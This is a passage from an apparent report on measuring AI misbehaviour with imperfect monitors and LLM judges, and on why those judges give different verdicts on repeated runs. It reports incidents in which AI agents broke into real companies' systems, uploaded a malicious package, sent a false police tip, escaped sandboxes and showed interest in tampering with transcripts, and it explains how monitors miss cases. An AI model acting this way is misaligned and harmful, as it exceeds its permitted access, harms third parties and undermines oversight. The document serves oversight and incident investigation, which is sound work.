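Suppose a monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% flags 7% of runs. The true share of cases is (0.07 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02), or about 6.4%. In 1,000 runs, that is about 64 cases, of which the monitor catches 51 and misses 13. It also flags 19 harmless runs. The 70 flags are close to the true number of cases, but more than a quarter of them are false positives.

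If the same monitor flags 2% of runs, the formula gives zero. A collection of 100,000 runs would then have 2,000 flags and possibly no cases. If the monitor flags 1%, the formula gives a negative share, usually because the false positive rate was measured on transcripts unlike those in the collection.

When the behaviour is rare, the estimated number of cases depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. If a monitor flags 2% of 100,000 runs, that implies no cases at a false positive rate of 2%, but about 1,300 at a rate of 1%. An investigator who knows the false positive rate only to within a percentage point can't tell which estimate is right.

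Comparisons between models need the same correction. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the flagged share fell from 4% to 2%, and the monitor had a false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 80% for both models. The true share would have fallen by two-thirds, from 3.8% to 1.3%. But if the monitor caught only 40% of Astra's cases, because Astra's reasoning contained less evidence of misbehaviour, the true share would have fallen by only a third, to 2.6%.

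In its September 2026 assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic advised readers to be more cautious about absolute rates from a single classifier than about comparisons between conditions. That is good advice when the conditions are nearly identical. In one experiment from the assessment, researchers reran the model Claude Mythos 5 from points just before a harmful action and inserted a reminder of what the task allowed. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last, and 40% of the time when three turns of the model's own activity followed the reminder. To produce a gap that wide through error alone, the LLM grader that scored the reruns would have had to make very different errors on very similar transcripts. A monitor's error rates could differ much more when the comparison is between two different models.

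Human review removes many false positives, but reviewers also dismiss some correct flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this happened with training environments, the tasks a model practises on. Monitors flagged some environments as flawed, but reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A count of confirmed flags can therefore be too low even if the monitor missed nothing.

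### Combining verdicts with a small labelled sample

The Rogan–Gladen correction relies on error rates measured elsewhere. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and three colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the monitor's errors on the collection being investigated. Investigators run the monitor over the whole collection, label a small random sample by hand, and use the sample to correct the monitor's total.

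Suppose a monitor flags 7% of 100,000 runs, and reviewers then label 500 randomly chosen runs without seeing the verdicts. The monitor had flagged 40 of the 500, but the reviewers judge 9 of those harmless and find 6 cases it missed. They therefore count 37 cases, so the monitor's count was too high by 3 in 500, or 0.6 percentage points. Subtracting that from 7% gives an estimated rate of 6.4%, with a 95% margin of about 1.5 points either way.

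The reviewers' labels alone would have given 7.4%, with a margin of about 2.3 points. The sample contained a higher share of flagged runs than the whole collection (8% against 7%), and the method adjusts for that. Without the monitor, reviewers would have needed to label about twice as many runs to get the same margin.

The estimate remains valid even if the monitor is poor, because the sample reveals the monitor's errors. A poor monitor makes the margin of error wider. The method does require a truly random sample and correct labels.

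METR's estimate that about 20% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were interested in tampering with their transcripts is probably too low. Reading a sample of 100 transcripts would have been a suitable way to make the estimate, because the behaviour was common enough to turn up often in a sample of that size. But at a million tokens each, the transcripts would take one person about two and a half years to read.

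The method does much less for rare behaviour, because a random sample of a few hundred runs will probably contain no cases at all.

### Missed cases among the unflagged runs

The 3 ÷ *n* rule for false alarms also works for misses. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged runs and none is a case, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of all the unflagged runs are cases. For 140,000 unflagged runs, that limit is about 140 cases. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, so it would be wrong to report either 140 missed attacks or none.

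Reading more lowers the limit slowly. Reviewers would have to read about 36,000 of the 140,000 runs to bring it down to 10, and 95% of the runs to rule out even a single missed case with 95% confidence. These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every case they read. If they recognise only 80% of cases, the limit of 140 becomes 175.

For a single run, an investigator can express the weight of a missing flag as a likelihood ratio, which is the share of true cases the monitor leaves unflagged divided by the share of harmless runs it leaves unflagged. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the ratio is about 0.1, so a missing flag cuts the odds of misbehaviour to about a tenth of what they were.

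That calculation assumes the monitor received the run. If it received only 60% of runs, and nobody knows which, it would catch 90% of 60%, or 54% of all cases. The ratio rises to 0.46, so a missing flag only about halves the odds. Missing parts of transcripts weaken a negative result in the same way.

### How lawyers test the discarded pile

Lawyers have dealt with this problem for more than a decade. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents, software learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and the lawyers discard those ranked too low to be worth reading. A federal court in New York approved this kind of review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), one of the first American decisions to do so.

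Lawyers use an elusion test to estimate how many relevant documents they have missed. They read a random sample from the discarded pile, and the share that is relevant is the elusion rate. If 30 of 3,000 sampled documents are relevant, the rate is 1%, and a discarded pile of 900,000 probably contains about 9,000 relevant documents.

A low elusion rate can be misleading on its own. A review that missed 9,000 relevant documents could have found 90% of them (81,000 of 90,000) or only 10% (1,000 of 10,000) with the same elusion rate. The party that did the search has a reason to quote the 1% elusion rate, so the other side should ask for the recall, or sensitivity.

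A 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a price-fixing case against chicken producers, set out an especially careful version. The parties had to assemble a validation sample of 3,000 documents: 500 that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software had excluded before anyone read them. Someone who knew the case well then labelled all 3,000 without being told which group each came from. This method tests the human reviewers as well as the software, and an incident investigation could copy it almost unchanged.

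The legal standard is harder to apply to incident investigations. Courts expect a reasonable search in proportion to the case, and the *Broiler Chicken* order treated a recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate search. But a company that had found 75% of its agents' break-ins could not justifiably claim that there were no others.

Break-ins are also much rarer than relevant documents. Suppose a sweep of 141,000 runs found six cases and missed another six. Reviewers who read 3,000 of the unflagged runs would have about a 12% chance of finding any of the missed cases. An elusion test like this can rule out hundreds of missed cases, but not six.

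### Anthropic's first scan and the batch it missed

Anthropic's search of its own records shows another way to miss a case. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a very fast review that began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Staff stopped all cyber evaluations that day after finding transcripts in which Claude may have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents, and Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

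All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. In these exercises, a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
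- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

That made six runs out of 141,006. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything, so a lack of outside complaints is weak evidence that nothing happened. Anthropic was also unlikely to notice by itself, because before the incidents it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. If the sample had been 10%, for example, an incident confined to one run would have had a 90% chance of going unreviewed.

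The 141,006 runs were supposed to be all the runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic changed the description to runs in which "we believed" it could have. To save time, the company had relied on AI agents to search the records, and they missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation.

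The missed batch contained a fourth incident, from January, months earlier than any of the others. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had disabled its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the setup prevented it. It then broke into an outside system, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it ran out of computing budget.

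An elusion test on the 141,006 runs could not have found this incident, however many runs people read, because the batch was not among them. Anthropic needed to check that the list of runs was complete, for instance by comparing it with a record of every evaluation launched, or with network logs showing which machines had contacted outside addresses. Anthropic never said there had been only three incidents, but readers of the July post could easily have concluded that there were.

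### The scan of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then ran a much broader search. It first scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking, for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

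Reading transcripts at random does little to test a search of this size. If people read 3,000 of the 472 million transcripts that the first scan set aside and found nothing, the rest could still contain about 470,000 cases. A better argument for the first scan is that an agent can hardly attack an outside system without an address appearing somewhere in its transcript, and a simple rule that looks for addresses is much easier to check than a judge's opinion.

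The second stage is harder to assess because it depended on Claude's judgement of what each transcript showed. Claude found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but its sensitivity could still be as low as 47% at the usual 95% confidence level. The four incidents were also similar, since they all came from one partner's exercises, and Anthropic knew about them before it ran the scan.

Anthropic's tests showed that its new offline monitors, which read a model's chain of thought after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most concerning of the four. The model had concluded that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated that conclusion as correct. Claude's second-stage review did catch the incident, but a similar case that Anthropic did not already know about might still have got through.

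The scan is therefore good evidence that there weren't many similar break-ins, but much weaker evidence that there wasn't a fifth. METR's investigation could strengthen this evidence, because the agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### Less severe cases

"No other cases of similar or worse severity" also leaves room for milder ones, and Anthropic reported some a month later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), dated 9 October, groups them into four categories:

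- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using URL shorteners to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Claude sent an invented tip through one of the forms, a police department's tip page. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as significantly less severe than the four break-ins.

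None of this contradicts the September finding, but that finding depended heavily on how "severity" was defined. Anthropic chose the definition, and a police department that received a false tip might have defined it differently.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the October post gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. Readers therefore can't calculate a rate or compare the result with later reports. Anthropic had looked for more incidents as severe as the earlier ones and had "not found any to date", but it was still scanning a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts. A report that an unfinished search has found nothing needs to give the date and how much is left to search, but Anthropic gave only the date.

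### What "tens of thousands of incidents" counted

Totals also depend on what counts as one incident. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven runs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident that the 481-million-transcript assessment did not cover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs. Anthropic's tests therefore had four times as many incidents as the institute's, but two fewer runs in which they occurred.

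The denominators matter even more. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while nine in 43 is about one in five, but this difference doesn't measure how much worse the model behaved in the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas Anthropic's denominator included every run in which Claude might have had it.

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article published on 26 September, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The number came from unnamed sources and covered steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. It included both real use and internal tests, and in some of those tests the companies were trying to make their models misbehave. It also counted failed attempts to get around safeguards along with successful ones. Most of the incidents were not known to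 have caused any harm.

A very large total is unsurprising under a definition that broad. Mills notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not complete any other way. A million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. If the total also includes unchecked monitor flags, false positives could make up much of it.

So "tens of thousands" is compatible with Anthropic's four break-ins and with the California complaint's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, because the three figures count different things. The Axios figure suggests that the companies had a great deal left to review, but an investigator could not use it to count attacks or work out which company's models behaved worse.

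### Runs that no monitor covered

When no monitor is running, a missing flag has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds of misbehaviour. Some of OpenAI's training runs had no monitoring until an outside test in 2026 exposed the gap, so the absence of flags on those runs was not evidence for or against misbehaviour.

Anthropic had a similar gap in its safeguards against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging.

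Someone who searched the logs for flags from those platforms would find none in almost a year of records. To learn whether anyone had asked for help with a weapon, they would have to run a classifier over the raw transcripts.

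## Why the same judge can return a different verdict

An LLM judge can flag a transcript on Monday and clear it on Tuesday, even if nobody has changed the model or its instructions. If METR's investigators had repeated their twelve sweeps, GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have returned somewhat different lists each time. An opposing expert can expose this inconsistency by running the judge twice. Investigators should therefore know the judge's repeatability, which is how often it returns the same verdict on the same item when its model and instructions stay the same.

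### Random sampling and the temperature setting

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the logits into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next step.

A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is. The probability of a token with logit *z* is proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), so lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. Suppose that at temperature 1 a judge has a 60% chance of writing "unsafe" as its verdict and a 40% chance of writing "safe". At temperature 0.5 the chances are about 69% and 31%, and at 0.1 they are about 98% and 2%. At temperature zero the software skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest logit.

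At temperature 1, this judge would answer "safe" in four runs out of ten. Some services no longer allow the obvious remedy of setting the temperature to zero. Anthropic's platform returns an error if a customer sets a non-default temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. One GPT-5 model accepted only the default of 1, according to an error message that a user posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

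Some services let customers set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. But a fixed seed or a temperature of zero guarantees the same text only if the logits are also the same in every run, and on a busy server they usually are not.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. As a result, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum.

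A computer that keeps three significant digits can get different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

The order of addition also changes results in the number formats that language models use. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, while adding 1.0 before the second small number gives exactly 1. Both orders give the same result in FP32, a 32-bit format with more digits. But FP32 also rounds, and the order still changes the result there when adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

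A model adds up thousands of products to get a single internal value, in layer after layer. Its logits therefore shift slightly when the order of addition changes.

### How a server's load changes the order

The operations that a language model normally uses to produce text add their numbers in a fixed order, as long as the batch size stays the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, rejects the popular explanation that the order varies because the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. When a GPU multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times, the results were identical to the last bit.

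The batch is the group of requests that a server processes together, and its size changes as requests arrive and finish. GPU software uses the batch size to decide how to divide up the sums. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a row of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If the row is alone, the GPU splits it between two cores to keep both busy, and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If there are four rows, each core takes whole rows and adds the numbers in each row one after another.

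A judge's logits depend on how many other requests the server was handling at the time. No text leaks from one customer's request into another's, but an investigator who repeats a request can't recreate the original load. Someone who knew every request in the batch could in principle repeat the computation exactly, but providers are unlikely to keep that information, let alone share it.

Hardware also makes a difference. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in twelve set-ups that differed only in GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In BF16, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the set-ups, but it did not vary in FP32.

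### How one word can reverse a verdict

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the most probable token is usually well ahead of the others. They can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model wrote identical text in two set-ups until one word differed. In the first, that word was "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the second, it was "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know".

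Each word a model writes depends on the words before it, so one different word can change the rest of the answer. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The first 102 tokens were always the same. From the 103rd, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct. By 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different versions, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

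A judge that reasons before rating can diverge in the same way. Suppose its reasoning begins "The agent logged in with credentials it had", and the next word is a near tie between "been" and "found". If it writes "been", the sentence will probably end with "given", and the judge may then explain that the access was authorised and rate the transcript 2 out of 5. If it writes "found", it may then describe a theft and rate the transcript 5.

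Long reasoning produces more near ties. The nine-point variation came from a model that writes long chains of thought, and the length of its answers also varied by about 9,000 tokens. The two models that don't reason this way varied by less than two points on the same problems. Reasoning often makes a judge more accurate, however, so there is a trade-off between accuracy and consistency.

A classifier that returns one score has much less opportunity to diverge. Rounding might change a score from 0.8600 to 0.8601, but the verdict changes only if the threshold lies between the two.

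Load can also affect whether a model answers. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) examined whether batching changes models' refusals of unsafe requests. About 0.8% of outcomes flipped in its check with real batches, and the models' fragility ranged from zero to 2.4%. A sweep of 100,000 transcripts would have 800 changed outcomes at a flip rate of 0.8%.

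### What a fixed seed does on a hosted service

A seed fixes the random draws but not the judge's probabilities. Suppose each draw is a number between 0 and 1, and the software outputs "unsafe" if the draw is below the probability of "unsafe". A draw of 0.59995 then produces "unsafe" if that probability is 0.6000 and "safe" if it is 0.5999.

Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* shows what a model wrote when asked three times, with the same seed, for a story about how the universe began. The first two stories are identical. The third begins with the same text but then differs. Microsoft warns that longer outputs generally vary more.

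OpenAI's *Advanced usage* promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs with a seed. OpenAI also returns a code called a system fingerprint, which changes when the company alters the configuration that runs the model. An investigator can use this code to spot runs that are not comparable, but matching fingerprints don't guarantee matching text. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, similarly cautions that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature zero.

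### Batch-invariant inference and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab proposed making the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Three kinds of operation in a language model involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. The lab replaced all three with batch-invariant versions, which split each sum the same way every time. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical.

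The fix slows the model down because the fastest way to divide a sum depends on the batch size. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved attention operation cut the batch-invariant time to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software took.

Others have reported very different costs:

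- Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant operations cut the number of tokens a server produced per second by up to 74%. Their alternative pads every batch to the same size while the model is writing, and was 15% to 324% faster than the batch-invariant approach.
- *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding one request that needed exact repetition to ten that did not reduced the output of the whole batch by 56%.
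- *EigenAI* (2026) reports an increase in response time of only about 1.8% with specially written GPU code.

The loss seems to depend mostly on the model, the hardware and how much work engineers have put into the code. A 56% loss would be hard to accept when monitoring millions of runs live, but it would be minor in a retrospective sweep of 1,300 transcripts.

SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models, now offer deterministic modes to fix this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang built its mode on the work of Thinking Machines Lab. But turning on a deterministic mode doesn't guarantee determinism. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both programs by comparing logits bit by bit. vLLM's mode passed every test with Llama 3.1 8B, but every deterministic mode they tried had mismatches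 with Gemma 3 4B. When only the batch changed, between 193 and 256 of 296 comparisons matched, depending on the program and its settings.

Given these results, an investigator should test the exact combination of model, software and hardware. The results do not mean that a third of verdicts would flip, because a mismatch in the last bit of a logit usually leaves the text unchanged. Qin and colleagues built a system whose main parts are mathematically proven to be deterministic, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

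All these methods have limits that matter after an incident. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee holds only for the same hardware and software, among other conditions. Only the server's operator can turn on a deterministic mode, so a customer of a hosted service has to rely on the provider. The mode also can't reproduce a verdict from a server running without it, because it adds the numbers in a different order from the one that server used.

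### How often judges reverse themselves

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two older OpenAI models chose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. The verdicts almost never changed on about half of the questions, but on one question 56% differed from the most common verdict. That figure can exceed 50% because the judge could also declare a tie. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were similar in quality, which makes reversals more likely. The order of the answers was also shuffled between runs, so part of the 13.6% may reflect a preference for one position.

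At temperature zero, the rates fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. The second judge's verdicts still split evenly on one question.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on thousands of comparisons. In one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the comparisons. On the remaining 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Disagreement rates varied widely between judges. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons in that benchmark, while the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.7% in another. Ayyagari did not establish why.

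Yagubyan and Ayyagari define the flip rate differently. Yagubyan's is the share of runs outside the majority, while Ayyagari's is the share of *pairs* of runs that disagree. If a judge returns seven flags and three passes, the first is 30% and the second is 47% (21 of 45 pairs). An investigator who quotes a flip rate has to say which one it is.

Totals are much steadier than single verdicts. In Ayyagari's experiment, no model that beat the benchmark's reference answers overall in one run lost to them in another. The same should hold for a sweep. If a judge flagged each of 1,000 borderline transcripts half the time, almost every run would return between 470 and 530 flags, even though about 500 transcripts would get a different verdict in the second run than in the first. A report could then give the total with some confidence, but it should not name any particular agent based on one flag.

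Results from other studies are hard to reconcile. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, the most consistent judge in *Rating Roulette* (2025) was a Qwen 3 model, which gave the same judgement in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), another Qwen 3 judge agreed with its own majority verdict 99.5% of the time on the same test set. Repeatability apparently depends a great deal on the settings and on how researchers put the question, so investigators cannot use these rates in place of testing the judge used in their own investigation.

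The tasks also differed from incident work, since most were about the quality of chatbot answers. A judge would probably change its verdict less often on an obvious break-in, and perhaps more often on whether an agent had considered alerting a human.

### Measuring and reporting repeatability

The basic test is to run the judge many times on the same transcript, with everything fixed, and report the share of runs that produced a flag. That share needs a confidence interval, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the long-run share. If a judge flags a transcript in 7 runs out of 10, the 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 93%. With 70 flags in 100 runs, it narrows to about 60% to 79%. Even ten flags in ten runs are compatible with a judge that would flag the transcript only 69% of the time.

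Like a rating, this share needs its own likelihood ratio from a validation study, because seven flags in ten does not mean a 70% chance that the agent misbehaved.

Several practical details affect the result:

- Investigators should fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them. Otherwise someone can keep running the judge until it returns the verdict they want.
- It is better to spread the runs over different hours, since runs sent together may meet similar server loads.
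- Some services may store an answer and return it again, which makes a judge look steadier than it is. Ayyagari could not rule this out completely and therefore treats the measured rates as a lower bound.
- Runs without a usable verdict need their own count. In one of Ayyagari's early tests, about 24% of a judge's replies were unreadable, mostly because they hit the length limit before reaching the verdict. Forcing the judge to answer in a fixed format removed nearly all of these failures.

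At $5 per million tokens, one sweep over 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each costs $6,500, so running all twelve sweeps ten times would cost $780,000. It would be cheaper to rerun the judge on every transcript that a finding depends on, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample has to include unflagged transcripts, because only those can produce new flags.

Repeated runs can also show whether the original verdict was typical. If the log contains one flag but the same judge flags the transcript in only 1 of 20 later runs, the original flag was probably a fluke, though it can still be evidence of notice.

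### What majority voting removes and what it leaves

Taking a majority vote across several runs makes the outcome more predictable. If a judge flags a transcript 70% of the time and the runs are independent, a majority of three runs will flag it 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven will flag it 92%.

Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs does not necessarily make the result more accurate, because it makes the judge's most frequent verdict even more likely, including when that verdict is wrong. For example, if a transcript shows a real attack and the judge flags it only 30% of the time, the majority of eleven runs will flag it only 8% of the time.

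The best rule therefore depends on the purpose. In a search for leads, it makes sense to read any transcript that the judge flags at least once. Ten runs would catch that attack 97% of the time. This rule also produces more false alarms, because a harmless transcript with a 1% chance of a flag per run has nearly a 10% chance of at least one flag in ten runs. For evidence, a majority is a more sensible minimum, and the report should give the split, since six votes to five and eleven to none are very different results.

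Harder cases need more votes. Yagubyan found that a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and 11 votes raised this to 95%. On the harder half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and even 50 were not always enough for 95%. Investigators could start with a few runs on each transcript and add more only where the votes are split.

Voting also doesn't correct errors that all the runs share, such as the leniency that METR suspected in Sol. When Yagubyan reworded the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions, even though they came from the same company. Some of the runs would be better used to try different models and differently worded instructions.

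### Should a verdict have to repeat exactly?

There are good reasons to require bit-for-bit repetition. If an outside expert reruns a deterministic judge and gets exactly the recorded output, the match is strong evidence that the stated model and instructions produced it and that nobody altered it later. If the judge varies from run to run, a different result could come from chance, tampering or the wrong model, and the expert can't easily tell which. Exact repetition also removes the temptation to rerun the judge until it gives a convenient answer. Deterministic judges run more slowly, but that is a weak objection for retrospective work.

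The strongest counterargument is that courts accept fingerprint examiners, who do not always repeat their own decisions. In the retest by Ulery and colleagues, examiners changed roughly one in ten of their identifications and exclusions, and the changes were concentrated on particular pairs of prints. LLM judges' verdicts also vary mainly on a minority of items. When examiners saw four of their false matches again, they repeated none of them, so a second look by the same examiner would have exposed those mistakes. Some variation can be useful because it draws attention to doubtful decisions.

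This comparison makes LLM judges look a little better than they should. Examiners who changed their minds mostly moved to "inconclusive", but a judge that can only answer yes or no can change its verdict only by reversing it. The examiners also made their two decisions seven months apart, while a judge's verdict can change within a minute. However, a judge keeps no memory between runs, so investigators can rerun it on the disputed transcript to measure how often its verdict changes.

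A strict rule would also exclude almost every original verdict developers have recorded, and most verdicts from hosted services. It might lead investigators to choose a weaker judge just because they can run it on their own machines.

Deterministic software can hide how close a case is. When a borderline transcript makes two verdicts almost equally likely, the software returns the same one every time. A hundred identical runs would not show that an extra space in the instructions might change the verdict. To find out, investigators have to change something that ought not to matter, such as the wording of the instructions.

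On balance, a verdict should be usable even if it cannot be repeated exactly, because a measured flag share, with its interval, gives a decision-maker most of what they need. But it is reasonable to expect exact repetition from a developer that runs its own judge on its own hardware, especially if the developer wants others to rely on a count that nobody can check by reading. That developer should publish both the exact record and a test of how easily small changes reverse the verdict.

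Neither would show that the verdicts are correct. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong output. For example, *Reliability without Validity* tested 15 judges on MT-Bench and found that Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent when nothing changed. It also changed its verdict most often when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, doing so on 18.9% of the items.

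## Recording the monitor's version and running it again later

To measure how repeatable a judge is, an investigator has to run it again with the same model, instructions and settings, which is possible only if somebody recorded them. Monitor logs often omit these details. For example, the moderation record for the war film included the classifier's name but neither the image nor the thresholds.

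### What to store with each verdict

The table uses an invented case to show what a complete record could contain. In this case, a developer's own judge reads part of an agent's run while the agent is still working, rates it 4 out of 5 for suspicion, and flags it.

| Field | Sample entry | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Item and time | Run 48213, steps 1–212; judged 8 July 2026, 14:03:22 UTC | Shows how much of the run existed when the judge rated it |
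| Model | judge-2026-05-14; hash of the weights (the model's numerical parameters) 3b7e…c19a | A developer can reuse a name, but changing a single weight changes the hash |
| Judge prompt and rubric | Version 12, full text | Defines what a 4 means; rewording can reverse a verdict |
| Policy | Network use policy, version 3, full text | Determines whether the agent was allowed to do what it did |
| Threshold | Flag at 4 or above | Error rates apply only at the threshold in force |
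| Sampling settings | Temperature 1; seed 771; low reasoning effort; limit of 4,000 output tokens | Affect how much verdicts vary and whether a reply gets cut off |
| Software and hardware | Inference server 4.2.1, deterministic mode off; BF16; eight H200 GPUs | Rounding differs between set-ups |
| Text received | 61,440 tokens, stored in full: steps 1–140 as a summary, steps 141–212 word for word, agent's reasoning left out | The judge could not assess anything it did not receive |
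| Output | Complete reply; rating of 4; flagged | Lets a reader check that the software extracted the rating correctly |

An investigator needs the prompt, policy, threshold and input text to understand the verdict. The hash, sampling settings, software and hardware matter mainly for repeating it. Everything except the input takes up almost no space, and the input doesn't take up much. A million tokens of English is about 4.5 megabytes, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would fit in 6 gigabytes.

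The input is easy to lose, however. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the assembled context window, the complete text that software puts together for a model, among the evidence that systems rarely keep. The stored transcript cannot replace it, because software may have shortened or summarised the transcript before the judge received it.

*Auto-review* describes a feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a second agent acts as a monitor and approves or denies actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. The reviewer receives a compact version of the transcript and the exact action requested, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks to gather missing context. An investigator who later gave it the full transcript, including the reasoning, would be testing a different monitor. To rerun the original review, they would also need the results of any checks,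 since the files may have changed. Codex keeps transcripts of these reviews by default, so much of this information should exist.

Even careful investigators can find it hard to keep track of versions. METR slightly changed the prompt for its sweep for deceiving humans between its second and third visits to OpenAI. It also used a "rail-free" version of GPT-5.6 Sol for some of its analysis, and did not rerun some early experiments after OpenAI supplied more transcripts. METR disclosed all of this, mostly in footnotes. But to repeat a particular result, someone would need to know which prompt, version of Sol and transcripts produced it. Three people with six days had more important work than recording those details by hand, but their software could have logged them automatically.

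*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months but does not prescribe log fields for things like tool calls. A company could presumably comply without recording which version of a judge produced a verdict.

### What a model's name guarantees

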